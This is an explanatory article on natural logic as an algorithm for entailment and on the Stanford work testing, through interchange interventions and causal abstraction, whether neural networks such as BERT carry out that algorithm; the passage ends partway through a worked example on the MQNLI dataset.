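# Compositional semantics and natural logic as hypotheses about what language models compute

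## How natural logic computes entailment from the parts of sentences

Natural logic is a family of methods for working out what follows from a sentence directly from its words, without first translating it into a formal language such as first-order logic. It belongs to formal semantics, the branch of linguistics that uses logic to study meaning. Between 2019 and 2021, a group of linguists, philosophers and computer scientists at Stanford University wrote a natural logic down as an explicit algorithm. They then tested whether neural networks that had learned to judge inferences from examples carry out that algorithm internally. Their experiments depend on the algorithm's intermediate steps as much as on its answers.

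### Inference and compositionality

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one sentence, the premise, relates logically to another, the hypothesis. In the usual version, a pair gets the label *entailment* if the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* if the hypothesis cannot be true when the premise is, and *neutral* if neither holds. For example, "Fido is a dog" entails "Fido is an animal", contradicts "Fido is a cat", and is neutral towards "Fido is hungry".

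The task matters to linguists because it looks like a minimum test of understanding. MacCartney (2009) argues in *Natural Language Inference* that a system that cannot identify the implications of a sentence cannot be said to understand it. In practice, the task uses a looser standard than logical entailment. In one of MacCartney's examples, the premise is that several airlines in a poll saw their costs grow more than expected, and the hypothesis is that some companies in the poll reported cost increases. The hypothesis does not strictly follow, since the companies might all have kept their costs private. Ordinary readers accept it anyway, so the pair counts as an entailment. The experiments on neural networks mostly use inferences that hold in the strict sense.

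Before neural networks became the standard approach, the two obvious ways to build an NLI system both had problems. One was to translate the two sentences into logic and run a theorem prover. Natural sentences can rarely be translated accurately, and one such system, from 2005, found proofs for fewer than 4% of the problems in a standard test set. The other was to measure how many words the sentences share. This is robust, but it misses small words that can change whether the inference holds. For example, "Every firm saw its costs grow" entails "Every big firm saw its costs grow", but if "some" replaces "every" in both sentences, the inference fails even though the overlap is the same. In 2009, MacCartney and Manning's *An extended model of natural logic* proposed a middle way that treats words like "every" and "not" precisely and leaves out most of the rest of meaning.

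Natural logic rests on the principle of compositionality, which holds that the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and on how the grammar combines them. The grammatical combination explains why "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" differ in meaning despite having the same words. The principle is usually credited to the German logician Gottlob Frege, as *On the history of the question of whether natural language is “illogical”* (History and Philosophy of the Language Sciences, 2013) does. MacCartney extends the principle to inference, holding that one can compute some of what an expression entails from what its parts entail. MacCartney concedes that the theory will not explain many other entailments, even for sentences whose meaning is compositional.

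### Monotonicity

Everyone who dances moves, so the set of dancers lies inside the set of things that move. In a simple affirmative sentence, entailment goes from the smaller set to the larger one, so "Matilda dances" entails "Matilda moves". Adding "not" reverses the direction, so "Matilda does not move" entails "Matilda does not dance". But "Matilda does not dance" does not entail "Matilda does not move", because she could be walking.

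Semanticists describe this by treating words like "not" as functions that take an expression and return a larger one. Whenever *x* entails *y*, an upward monotone function *f* guarantees that *f(x)* entails *f(y)*, and a downward monotone one guarantees that *f(y)* entails *f(x)*. Icard and Moss (2014) stress in *Recent Progress on Monotonicity* that monotonicity is a semantic property of functions, even though much of its appeal is that one can often determine it from a sentence's grammar.

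"Some" is upward monotone in its noun ("some parrots talk" entails "some birds talk"), while "no" is downward monotone in its noun ("no fish talk" entails "no carp talk"). "Most" is neither in its noun, since "most humans talk" doesn't entail "most animals talk", or vice versa. "Every" is downward monotone in its noun ("every animal slept" entails "every dog slept") but upward monotone in its verb phrase ("every dog waltzed" entails "every dog danced").

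Two nested reversals cancel. MacCartney and Manning's example is "Nobody can enter without pants". Pants are clothes, and "without" reverses the direction of entailment, so being without clothes entails being without pants. "Nobody" reverses it again, so the sentence entails "Nobody can enter without clothes". A system can derive this just by carrying the relation between "pants" and "clothes" up through the structure of the sentence and reversing it at each downward operator, without representing the situation the sentence describes.

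### Seven relations between expressions

Monotonicity handles only containment, where one set lies inside another. It cannot use the fact that two sets exclude each other, so it misses simple inferences such as the one from "Stimpy is a cat" to "Stimpy is not a poodle", which depends on no cat being a dog. MacCartney and Manning's main addition was a larger range of relations.

MacCartney and Manning derive their basic relations between terms by counting patterns of set membership. Any two sets *x* and *y* divide the universe *U* of everything under discussion into four regions: the things in both sets, those only in *x*, those only in *y*, and those in neither. Each region is either empty or not, which makes 16 possible patterns. In nine of them, at least one of the two sets is empty or equal to *U*. MacCartney and Manning drop those nine because, they argue, people seldom use terms that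 apply to nothing (like "round square cupola") or to everything (like "exists"). Seven patterns remain, and every pair of ordinary terms fits exactly one of them.

| Semantic relation | Definition | Empty regions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| equivalence | x = y | only x; only y | couch, sofa |
| forward entailment | x ⊂ y | only x | crow, bird |
| reverse entailment | x ⊃ y | only y | bird, crow |
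| negation | x ∩ y = ∅ and x ∪ y = U | both; neither | human, nonhuman |
| alternation | x ∩ y = ∅ and x ∪ y ≠ U | both | cat, dog |
| cover | x ∩ y ≠ ∅ and x ∪ y = U | neither | animal, nonhuman |
| independence | all other cases | none | hungry, hippo |

"Animal" and "nonhuman" stand in the cover relation because everything is at least one of the two, and some things, such as horses, are both. Few pairs of English words are naturally related this way, but the system needs cover because negation produces it.

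The relations also apply to whole sentences if one thinks of a sentence as the set of possible situations in which it is true. Two sentences alternate, for instance, when no situation makes both true and some situation makes both false. The relation from premise to hypothesis then determines which of the three NLI labels a pair gets. Equivalence and forward entailment give entailment, negation and alternation give contradiction, and the other three give neutral. The labels are therefore much coarser than the relations. For example, a pair in which the hypothesis entails the premise gets the same label as a pair with no connection.

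Independence is also by far the most common relation, which MacCartney makes exact by counting pairs of sets. A universe of *n* things has 4ⁿ ordered pairs of sets, of which 4ⁿ − 4·3ⁿ + 6·2ⁿ − 4 are independent. That is 78% of the pairs when *n* is 10 and nearly 99% when *n* is 20. Independence is therefore the sensible default when there is no information to the contrary, and the algorithm falls back on it whenever it runs into difficulty.

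### The algorithm

Given a premise and a hypothesis, the procedure has four steps.

1. Find a sequence of atomic edits that turns the premise into the hypothesis. An atomic edit deletes, inserts or replaces one word or phrase.
2. For each edit, determine the lexical relation, which depends only on the words in the edit.
3. Project that relation up the tree of the sentence, adjusting it at each operator on the way, to get the relation between the sentence before the edit and the sentence after it.
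4. Join the resulting relations along the whole sequence.

The lexical relation for a replacement is the relation between the two words, which a dictionary-like resource can often supply. Deleting a modifier usually gives forward entailment, since a red car is a car, and inserting one gives reverse entailment. Some words need their own entries. Inserting or deleting "not" gives the negation relation. Deleting "refused to" gives alternation, because whoever refused to fight did not fight. Deleting "former" from "former student" also gives alternation, while "alleged spy" and "spy" are independent. Quantifiers are also related to one another. "Every" forward-entails "some", "some" and "no" are negations of each other, and "no" and "every" are in alternation.

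Projection is the compositional step. Each operator has a projectivity signature, a table that lists, for each of the seven relations two expressions can have, the relation that results when the operator applies to both. The simplest signature is that of "not", which swaps forward entailment with reverse entailment and alternation with cover, and leaves equivalence, negation and independence unchanged.

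All of this follows from the four regions. Taking the complement of both sets swaps the "both" region with the "neither" region, and swaps the two "only" regions. In alternation the "both" region is empty, so after "not" has applied the "neither" region is empty, which is cover. For example, nobody is both wholly French and wholly German, as MacCartney and Manning use the terms, so everybody is either not French or not German.

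Other operators lose information. "Some" turns alternation into independence, since "someone was early" and "someone was late" can be true or false in any combination. But "every" keeps alternation in its verb phrase, so "everyone was early" rules out "everyone was late", provided there is at least one person. In principle there are 7⁷ possible signatures, more than 800,000. MacCartney and Manning guess that natural languages use no more than a handful.

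Joining combines the relation between *x* and *y* with the relation between *y* and *z* to give the relation between *x* and *z*. Two forward entailments join to forward entailment. Two negations join to equivalence, because the opposite of the opposite is the original. Alternation followed by negation gives forward entailment. For example, no fish are human, and everything is either human or nonhuman, so fish are nonhuman. The monotonicity calculus lacked this join, which is needed to get from "Stimpy is a cat" to "Stimpy is not a poodle". Replacing "cat" with "dog" gives alternation and inserting "not" gives negation, and these join to forward entailment. Replacing "dog" with "poodle" gives reverse entailment, which "not" flips to forward entailment. Joining the two forward entailments gives forward entailment for the whole inference.

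Of the 49 joins, 32 give one definite relation and 17 give a set of possible relations. Joining alternation with alternation, for example, gives different results for different terms. Gasoline excludes water and water excludes petrol, but gasoline is petrol. A pistol is not a knife and a knife is not a gun, but a pistol is a gun. Roses exclude orchids and orchids exclude daisies, and roses also exclude daisies. We can conclude only that the first and last terms do not together cover the whole universe, which leaves five of the seven relations possible. Independence belongs to all 17 sets, so MacCartney's program, NatLog, replaces each set with independence.

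### A worked example

Let the premise be "Every animal slept" and the hypothesis "Some dog slept". Two edits separate them. Suppose the noun changes first.

| Edit | Sentence after the edit | Lexical relation | After projection | Joined so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (premise) | Every animal slept | | | |
| "animal" to "dog" | Every dog slept | reverse entailment | forward entailment | forward entailment |
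| "every" to "some" | Some dog slept | forward entailment | forward entailment | forward entailment |

The first edit replaces "animal" with the narrower term "dog", so the lexical relation is reverse entailment. The noun position of "every" is downward monotone, which flips the relation to forward entailment. If every animal slept, then every dog slept. The second edit replaces "every" with "some", which is also a forward entailment, and no operator has scope over the quantifier to change it. Joining two forward entailments gives forward entailment, so the label is entailment.

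The second edit, from "Every dog slept" to "Some dog slept", is valid only if there are dogs. If there are none, "Every dog slept" is true by the usual convention of logic, because no dog stayed awake, but "Some dog slept" is false. The inference from "Every animal slept" to "Some dog slept" then fails too. MacCartney and Manning rule this case out by assuming that no term is empty, though the first edit is valid without that assumption.

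Reversing the quantifiers gives the premise "Some animal slept" and the hypothesis "Every dog slept". The nouns are the same and their lexical relation is again reverse entailment, but "some" is upward monotone in its noun and preserves this relation. Going from "some" to "every" also gives reverse entailment, with the same assumption about dogs. Joining the two relations gives reverse entailment, so the hypothesis entails the premise but the premise does not entail the hypothesis, and the label is neutral. A system that compared only the nouns, or noted only which words occur, could not distinguish the two problems.

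The order of edits can change the result. In the first pair, suppose the quantifier is changed before the noun. "Every animal slept" forward-entails "Some animal slept", this time assuming that there are animals. Replacing "animal" with "dog" under "some" then gives reverse entailment. The join of forward entailment and reverse entailment is undetermined, because both outer sentences entail the middle one, and two sentences that entail a third can be related in almost any way. The possible relations include the correct one, but the algorithm replaces them with independence and so outputs neutral for a valid inference. NatLog avoids this error with a rule of thumb that puts substitutions of ordinary words before edits to downward operators such as "every".

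*Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) uses the same pair of phrases and treats "every" and "some" as one combined operator on the two nouns, so the question of order does not arise. The Stanford experiments later adopted this variant.

### Origins and limits

Natural logic has roots in Aristotle's syllogisms, the medieval scholastics and Leibniz, and the linguist George Lakoff gave it its modern name in 1970. *A Brief History of Natural Logic* (van Benthem, 2007) recalls the example that was supposed to show students in the 1960s why modern logic had replaced the traditional kind: all horses are animals, so all horse tails are animal tails. This inference is hard to handle with syllogisms but easy with monotonicity. In the truism "all horse tails are horse tails", the second "horse" is in an upward position, so it can be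 replaced with "animal".

Van Benthem suggested in the 1980s combining monotonicity with categorial grammar, a theory of syntax that already treats words as functions. Moss (2019), in *Monotonicity in Natural Language Inference*, traces the modern work to that suggestion. Víctor Sánchez Valencia turned it into a working calculus in a 1991 dissertation, with a procedure for marking each position in a sentence as upward or downward. MacCartney and Manning added the exclusion relations and an account of verbs like "refuse" and "manage" taken from Rowan Nairn, Cleo Condoravdi and Lauri Karttunen. Icard and Moss then worked on the formal foundations, and Moss moved the theory to a richer grammar so that it could run on ordinary test sets. Karttunen and Icard also worked on the experiments on networks. Karttunen co-wrote the 2019 paper with Geiger, and Thomas Icard, a philosopher at Stanford, joined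 the later studies.

The method's most serious weakness is that joining relations loses information that later joins never recover. MacCartney and Manning drew relations at random and found that it takes on average just five joins to reach the point where all seven relations are possible. Long edit sequences with a mistake or two therefore drift towards "neutral", and so do some short ones. For example, "Not all birds fly" and "Some birds do not fly" are equivalent by one of De Morgan's laws. The method needs three edits to turn one into the other, and all six orders of those edits leave the same five candidate relations. Equivalence is among them, so the result is consistent with the correct answer but much weaker. The combined operators of Geiger and colleagues fix this particular case.

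MacCartney found no real case in which the method, correctly applied, gives a wrong relation, but there is no proof that it never will. An anonymous reviewer constructed a hypothetical case in which English has an adverb that adds nothing to a verb's meaning but reverses entailments. Going from "John runs" with this adverb to "John moves", the algorithm would output forward entailment if it deleted the adverb first and reverse entailment if it changed the verb first. The two relations cannot both hold. No known word behaves like this, and it is hard to imagine what such a word would mean, so the problem is mostly theoretical.

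MacCartney thinks a proof of soundness would miss the point, because the theory models informal reasoning and the hard decisions lie outside the calculus, such as which sense of "bank" is meant, whether "three" counts as "several", and how far the scope of "every" extends. *Synthetic logic* (Djalali, 2014) gives the purely formal part a firmer basis. It recasts the table of joins as the rules of a proof system, leaving out the undetermined joins, and proves that the system can derive every relation between terms that follows from its premises. This result does not extend to projection.

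NatLog performed respectably on a narrow range of problems. MacCartney tested it on FraCaS, a collection of 346 textbook-style inference problems that a group of semanticists compiled in the 1990s. He used only 183 of them, because the method has no general way to combine several premises. NatLog labelled 70.5% of these correctly, against 55.7% for always answering "yes". When it predicted entailment, it was right 89% of the time. In almost two-thirds of its errors, it wrongly answered "unknown", the FraCaS name for neutral, as one would expect from the way joining works.

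NatLog's accuracy varied widely by type of problem. On the 44 problems about quantifiers it got all but one right, and MacCartney disputes the official answer to that one. On the 25 about ellipsis, where a sentence leaves words out for the reader to fill in, it got 24% right. These figures somewhat overstate the system's ability, since MacCartney corrected the edit sequences by hand and had developed NatLog with FraCaS in mind. On a larger set of 800 problems that were more natural and had only two labels, accuracy was 59%. So natural logic is a poor theory of inference in general, but a very good one for the small part that involves quantifiers, negation and words whose meanings contain or exclude one another. The Stanford group looked for natural logic in networks using this kind of inference.

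### What a network is

A neural network is a large calculation whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are learned from training examples, so nobody writes projectivity signatures into it. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token and mixes in information from the other tokens. By the upper layers, the vector for "dog" can depend on a "not" several words away.

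Google released BERT, the model used in most of the early experiments, in 2018. Its smaller standard version has 12 layers, and each vector in it contains 768 numbers. BERT is first trained mainly to guess hidden words in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training on the task of interest. For NLI, BERT receives the premise and hypothesis as one sequence, with a special marker at the front and another between them. A small classifier takes the last layer's vector for the front marker and outputs a label. When the label is wrong, the training procedure slightly adjusts the weights throughout the network to reduce the error.

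In ordinary fine-tuning, each example has only the final label, not the relation between "animal" and "dog" or how "every" affects that relation. If BERT computes either of these to reach its answer, the result must be somewhere in the vectors between the input and the classifier. For a pair of sentences totaling 20 tokens, the 12 layers produce 240 such vectors.

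## How a semantic theory becomes a testable causal model

Suppose BERT correctly labels the pair "Every animal slept" and "Some dog slept", along with thousands of similar pairs. It may have computed the relation between "animal" and "dog" and then adjusted it for "every", as natural logic does. But many different procedures can produce the same labels, so we can't tell from the labels alone which one BERT used.

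In 1982, the vision scientist David Marr distinguished several levels at which one can describe a system that processes information. At one extreme are its physical parts, such as neurons and their chemistry, and at the other is its behavior, meaning which outputs go with which inputs. Between them is the algorithmic level, the steps and intermediate results that lead from input to output. The two extremes are easy to study in a neural network, since anyone with a copy can inspect every weight and test any input. The claim that BERT uses natural logic is about the algorithmic level. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, adopted Marr's term and asked whether a network that handles negation correctly also carries out an algorithm for negation. To test this, they needed to define what it means for a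 network to have an intermediate result.

### Programs as causal models

An algorithm determines both its output and what that output would be if one of its intermediate variables had a different value. For the premise "Matilda does not move" and the hypothesis "Matilda does not dance", natural logic gives the label entailment. If the relation between the verbs had been forward entailment instead of reverse entailment, the label would have been neutral.

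Icard's *From Programs to Causal Models* (Amsterdam Colloquium, 2017) gives a general account of such what-if claims. It is about the meaning of subjunctive conditionals, such as "If Alf were in trouble, Bea would help", and does not discuss neural networks. Some semanticists had already analyzed these sentences with causal models, which are sets of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. To evaluate "if A were true, B would be true", one sets A to true, leaves the other rules alone and checks whether B is true. Setting a variable in this way is called an intervention. Icard defined the same operation for any computer program. The intervention adds instructions that set the chosen variable at the start and prevent later steps from overwriting it. The rest of the program runs as usual.

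This also gives every program a causal graph. One variable directly causes another if changing the first can change the second while everything else is held fixed.

Icard's main example shows that programs can support what-if claims that the usual causal models cannot. Bea and Cam would each help Alf if he were in trouble, unless the other was already helping. Each looks once, sees nobody helping, and gets ready to go. So if Alf were in trouble, both would go, but if Alf were in trouble and Bea were already going, Cam would not go. These two claims are inconsistent in the usual models, which are systems of equations, because if A leads to both B and C, then A and B together must lead to C. A four-line program makes both claims true by running both checks before anyone moves.

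This difference does not matter for the experiments on networks, because the algorithms tested there compute each variable only once. The Stanford group took from Icard the more basic point that an algorithm is already a causal model. A theory of meaning written as an algorithm therefore makes predictions about interventions, which researchers can check on a network. An algorithm used this way is called the high-level model.

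### Interchange interventions

Intervening on the high-level model is simple, because its variables have names and its values are readable. Intervening on the network is harder, because nobody knows in advance which 768 numbers would stand for "forward entailment" in BERT. Geiger, Richardson and Potts solved this by taking the numbers from another input. They called the procedure an interchange intervention, and it has three steps:

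1. Run the network on one input, the source, and save the vector at a chosen location.
2. Run the network on another input, the base, and replace the vector at that location with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers compute as usual and read the output.

The corresponding operation on the high-level model is to run it on the base with one variable set to the value it has on the source. Let *H* be the high-level model, *V* the variable, *N* the network and *L* the location. For a base *b* and a source *s*, the test is whether

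H[V ← V(s)](b) = N[L ← L(s)](b)

The left side is the output the algorithm predicts, and the right side is the network's actual output. The pairing of *V* with *L*, called the alignment, is a separate hypothesis. A failed test at one location therefore does not show that the network lacks the variable, because the network may store it somewhere else.

In Geiger and colleagues' example, the base is a negated pair in which "elms" replaces "trees". The lexical relation is reverse entailment, but the pair's label is entailment. In the source, "dogs" replaces "pugs", so the lexical relation is forward entailment. If *L* holds the lexical relation and the later layers use it, moving the source's vector into the base should change the label to neutral.

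Researchers had already intervened on networks in other ways. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) adjusted a language model's states mid-sentence to improve its subject-verb agreement. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) measured how much of the gender bias in OpenAI's GPT-2 passes through particular neurons. They did this by giving those neurons the values they would have if "man" replaced "nurse" in the input. The Stanford group added an explicit algorithm that predicts the result of every swap.

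### Adding three digits

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three digits, *x*, *y* and *z*. The high-level model adds them as a person might, first computing an intermediate variable *S* = *x* + *y* and then adding *z*. The hypothesis is that the network stores this sum *S* at some location *L*.

Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3), which sums to 6, and the source is (4, 5, 6), which sums to 15. On the source, *S* is 4 + 5 = 9. Running the high-level model on the base with *S* set to 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12. So if the alignment is right, the network should also output 12 when it runs on the base with the vector at *L* taken from the source. An output of 6 would mean the swap made no difference, and an output of 15 would suggest *L* holds the whole answer.

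A single success proves little, because another hypothesis may predict the same output. Suppose *L* held *y* + *z* instead. Its value on the source would be 11, and adding the base's first digit would again give 12. The source (4, 5, 9) would separate the two hypotheses, since storing *x* + *y* still predicts 12, while storing *y* + *z* predicts 1 + 14 = 15. The hypothesis therefore requires the equation to hold for every base and every source. Three digits give 1,000 inputs and so a million ordered pairs. Researchers can easily test all of these on a toy network, but for sentences they must sample.

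### Why a probe cannot settle the matter

A more common way to look for information inside a network is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's vectors as input and predicts, for example, the relation between two nouns. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain the information, but the network may not use it.

Geiger and colleagues prove this with another tiny network that adds three digits. Its three hidden units hold *x* + *y*, *x* + *y* + *z*, and *z*, and its output is a copy of the second unit. A probe can read *x* + *y* off the first unit perfectly, even though that unit has no effect on the output.

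A second network differs from the original only in its final step, which outputs the sum of the first and third units. On every input, the two networks have the same hidden values and the same output. A probe uses only the hidden values, so no probe can tell the networks apart. Interchange interventions can distinguish them, as the table shows for the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6).

| Swapped unit | Value on base | Value on source | Output if the network copies the second unit | Output if it adds the first and third |
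|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 3 | 9 | 6 | 12 |
| x + y + z | 6 | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| z | 3 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

Only the network in the last column carries out the algorithm that adds the first two digits and then the third.

A second problem with probes, which Vig and colleagues also mention, is that it is hard to separate what the network has learned from what the probe has learned. A powerful enough probe might learn the relation between "animal" and "dog" itself, from vectors that only identify the two words. Researchers can reduce this problem by keeping the probe small and comparing its accuracy on the real labels with its accuracy on random ones. These steps do not help with the first problem, since the probe in the toy network does not need to learn the relation itself.

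Unused information also seems to be common in real networks. Geiger and colleagues looked in BERT for the relation between two noun phrases. They found it with probes at nearly every location they tried, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few. Probes are still useful for finding candidate locations, and they take less compute than millions of swaps.

### Constructive abstraction

Matching outputs under swaps is evidence for the stronger claim that the high-level model accurately simplifies the network. The 2021 paper makes this claim precise using constructive abstraction, which Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern introduced in 2019 for causal models in general.

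Divide the network's neurons into groups, one for each high-level variable, with a leftover group for neurons that correspond to nothing. For each variable, choose a map that translates the values of its neurons into a value of the variable. The high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network if it makes no difference whether one intervenes on the network and then translates the result, or translates the intervention and then runs the high-level model. As a formula,

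τ(Run(N_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here *N_i* is the network after an intervention *i* on one or more of the groups, and *ω(i)* is the corresponding intervention on the high-level model. *Run* gives the values of all the variables, and *τ* translates the network's values into high-level ones. The equation must hold for every *i* for which *ω(i)* is defined.

For a high-level model with one intermediate variable, Geiger and colleagues prove that the equation holds if the interchange test succeeds for every base and source. With more variables, the test must also swap several locations at once, each with a value from its own source input. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that sees two pairs of shapes and must output true only if both pairs match or neither does. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs. Testing one intermediate variable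 takes 81², or 6,561, swaps, and testing both together takes 81³, or 531,441.

Constructive abstraction allows the high-level model to have far fewer connections than the network. In BERT, every vector depends on all the vectors in the layer below, whereas in natural logic the relation between two nouns depends only on the nouns. To see how the two can still match, suppose that a unit in the adding network holds *x* + *y* + *z*/100, and that the next layer rounds this to the nearest whole number before adding *z*. The unit depends on *z*, with a value of 9.06 on the source (4, 5, 6) and 9.03 on (4, 5, 3). The map translates both values into 9, so the high-level model needs no arrow from *z* to the sum. In the swap, 9.06 rounds to 9 and adding the base's *z* gives 12, as the high-level model predicts.

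This matters for linguistics because the missing arrows are part of what makes a theory compositional. If a location in BERT holds the relation between two noun phrases and nothing else that the later layers use, then changing the source sentence's verb from baking to selling should not affect the result. A vector that also carried the verb into later layers would fail some of the tests.

### Measuring partial success

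Trained networks rarely pass every test, so researchers measure how close they come, most often with interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which the Stanford group proposed in 2022. IIA is the share of interchange interventions in which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA equals ordinary accuracy.

An IIA score needs a baseline, because some swaps should not change the output. In the negation algorithm, the lexical relation has two values. If these are equally common, half of all swaps replace a relation with itself, so a location that a perfectly accurate network does not use still scores 50%. In the adding network, two random pairs of digits have the same sum 6.7% of the time, so an unused location scores only 6.7%. The experiments of 2020 and 2021 instead looked for large cliques, which are sets of examples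 in which every pair passes the test in both directions.

IIA is also an average, and a high average can hide a group of inputs on which the algorithm fails completely. Geiger and colleagues treat it as one of many possible measures of approximate abstraction. Each measure requires choosing which interventions to test, how to compare the results and how to combine the comparisons. Beckers, Halpern and Frederick Eberhardt, for instance, proposed using the worst case. The best measure depends on the purpose, and safety may require a perfect match on some inputs.

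### What it means to implement an algorithm

In the 2021 version of the theory, each high-level variable has its own group of neurons, but in practice one neuron often helps represent several things. *Causal Abstraction*, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025, extends the theory to such cases. In one of its examples, a small network computes whether two inputs are both 1. Two hidden units hold the inputs in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes both inputs, and changing either unit disturbs the information about both. After the coordinates are rotated back, each holds exactly one input, and a researcher can change either input without affecting the other.

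A rotation like this is a translation, meaning a reversible redescription of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define a network as implementing an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network. This definition depends on which translations are permitted, which might be only rotations and other linear maps, or a wider class.

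The definition contributes to an old philosophical debate about when a physical system carries out a computation. An early view required only that the system's successive states could be paired with the states of the computation. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that such pairings are so easy to find that nearly every system would count as carrying out nearly every computation. Requiring the pairing to respect interventions is much stricter, because the pairing must also be right about what would have happened if the states had been different. But the objection returns if any translation between the network's states and the algorithm's is allowed, since under mild assumptions a network that solves a task then implements every algorithm for that task. This became a practical problem when researchers began to learn translations from data.

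Geiger and colleagues accept this consequence and keep the permissive definition. They argue that an algorithm the system implements is a good explanation only if it also predicts what the system will do with untested inputs. An arbitrary translation fitted to known cases gives little reason to expect accurate predictions about new ones.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also ask when part of a network represents something. They require that the part carry information about the thing, that the network use this information in the task, and that the part be able to misrepresent the thing. Probes provide evidence about the first condition, and interchange interventions about the first two. The third is harder to apply. Suppose a network judges whether shapes match, and one pair of different shapes puts it in the state it normally enters for matching shapes. Strictly, the network implements an algorithm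 with an exception for that pair, and relative to that algorithm it makes no error. Its response is an error only relative to the simpler algorithm without the exception. They suggest that the simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation, for example because it predicts more. When BERT follows natural logic on most sentences but not all, there is the same choice between a simple algorithm with errors and a more complicated one without them.

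*A small foundational puzzle for causal theories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a related objection to the definition in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. In its example, a simplified model counts as a valid abstraction when two inputs always have the same value, but makes a wrong prediction once they differ. The post rejects the reply that the model was valid for the inputs it covered, arguing that the aim is to learn how the network works and to use that knowledge on new inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard would count the wrong prediction as a failure of explanation, while the post sees a flaw in the definition. In either case, an experiment needs inputs that vary independently. For instance, if every test sentence with "not" also had "every" as its subject's quantifier, swaps between those sentences could not show which of the two words reverses the relation.

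## The 2019 dataset of multiply quantified sentences

In 2019, Geiger and colleagues published the first paper in the Stanford series that required networks to learn natural logic. They generated artificial sentences with a grammar that can vary each word independently of the others, which ordinary text seldom does. Later papers call the dataset Multiply Quantified NLI (MQNLI). The 2019 study only compared the networks' labels with the correct ones, so its evidence is purely behavioral.

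In 2015, Samuel Bowman, Christopher Potts and Christopher Manning found that simple tree-shaped networks could learn the natural logic relations between sentences with one quantifier each, built from a vocabulary of nine content words. *Stress-Testing Neural Models of Natural Language Inference with Multiply-Quantified Sentences* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2018) used sentences with two quantifiers and a vocabulary of hundreds of words. The 2019 study used the same sentences but divided them differently between training and testing.

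### The sentences

Every sentence has nine slots in a fixed order: quantifier, adjective, noun, negation, adverb, verb, quantifier, adjective, noun, as in "Every tall kid does not happily kick some large rock". Each quantifier is "every", "not every", "some" or "no". Each slot for a noun, adjective, adverb or verb has 100 possible words, and the adjectives, the adverb and the negation are optional. This gives about 33 trillion sentences and more than 10²⁶ pairs. Earlier words always take scope over later ones, so the example has only one reading, that no tall kid happily kicks any large rock.

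The content words are made-up tokens, shown here as English words for readability. Any two different words in the same slot are independent, so "kid" and "baker" neither entail nor exclude each other. Keeping word meaning this simple isolates composition. If a network fails on these pairs, the cause cannot be missing knowledge about words, such as that pugs are dogs. The task is still complicated, because quantifiers and negation alone can produce all seven semantic relations between phrases.

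This simplicity also creates a shortcut. The total number of occurrences of "no", "not every" and "does not" in the two sentences is always even when the premise entails the hypothesis and odd when the two contradict each other. The hard part is therefore recognizing neutral pairs. On a test set with equal numbers of the three labels, a rule that used only this count and never predicted "neutral" would score 67%.

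Random sentence pairs would make a poor dataset because more than 99% of their adjective-noun phrases are independent of each other. Geiger and colleagues therefore sampled phrases so that equivalence, forward entailment, reverse entailment and independence were equally common. Even then, 98% of the sentence pairs were neutral, so they sampled again to balance the labels.

They assigned those labels using first-order logic rather than natural logic. They translated each pair into first-order logic and ran Prover9, an automated theorem prover, with the added assumption that no term is empty or applies to everything. The group's 2021 paper instead describes MQNLI as constructed with a natural logic model, but the labels are the same either way, because the 2019 paper reports that a learner based on natural logic recovers them perfectly. Natural logic has no general proof of soundness, so its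 agreement with a theorem prover on these sentences is also some evidence in its favor.

### Composition trees and joint projectivity

The learner in that check builds a composition tree, in which each node has a domain, the set of values it can take. Each node above the leaves also has a function that computes its value from the values of its children. The calculation starts with the words at the leaves and works up to the root, whose value is the answer.

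In MQNLI, the premise and the hypothesis share a single tree. It has 18 leaves, one for each slot of each sentence, and the two words from the same slot are siblings. The node above a pair of nouns or verbs gives their semantic relation, and the node above a pair of operators, such as two quantifiers, gives what Geiger and colleagues call a joint projectivity signature. Other nodes apply these signatures to the relations from the nodes below them.

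An ordinary projectivity signature assumes that the same operator applies to both expressions. A joint signature allows two different operators, *f* and *g*. Whenever *X* and *Y* stand in relation *R*,

the relation between f(X) and g(Y) is P_f/g(R)

If *f* and *g* are the same, this is the ordinary signature. The extension matters for pairs such as "Some dog eats" and "Every dog does not eat", which are negations of each other. MacCartney and Manning's method would classify them as independent. With joint signatures, "eats" and "does not eat" are in the negation relation, and the joint signature for "some" and "every" preserves that relation.

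The four quantifiers form 16 ordered pairs. Geiger and colleagues worked out signatures by hand only for "every", "some" and negation, since they could treat "no" as "not some" and derive the rest.

The table shows one of the paper's examples at each step up the tree. The premise is "Every tall kid happily kicks every rock" and the hypothesis is "No tall kid does not kick some large rock".

| Part of the premise | Part of the hypothesis | Relation |
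|---|---|---|
| happily kicks | kicks | forward entailment |
| rock | large rock | reverse entailment |
| happily kicks every rock | kicks some large rock | forward entailment |
| happily kicks every rock | does not kick some large rock | alternation |
| tall kid | tall kid | equivalence |
| whole premise | whole hypothesis | forward entailment |

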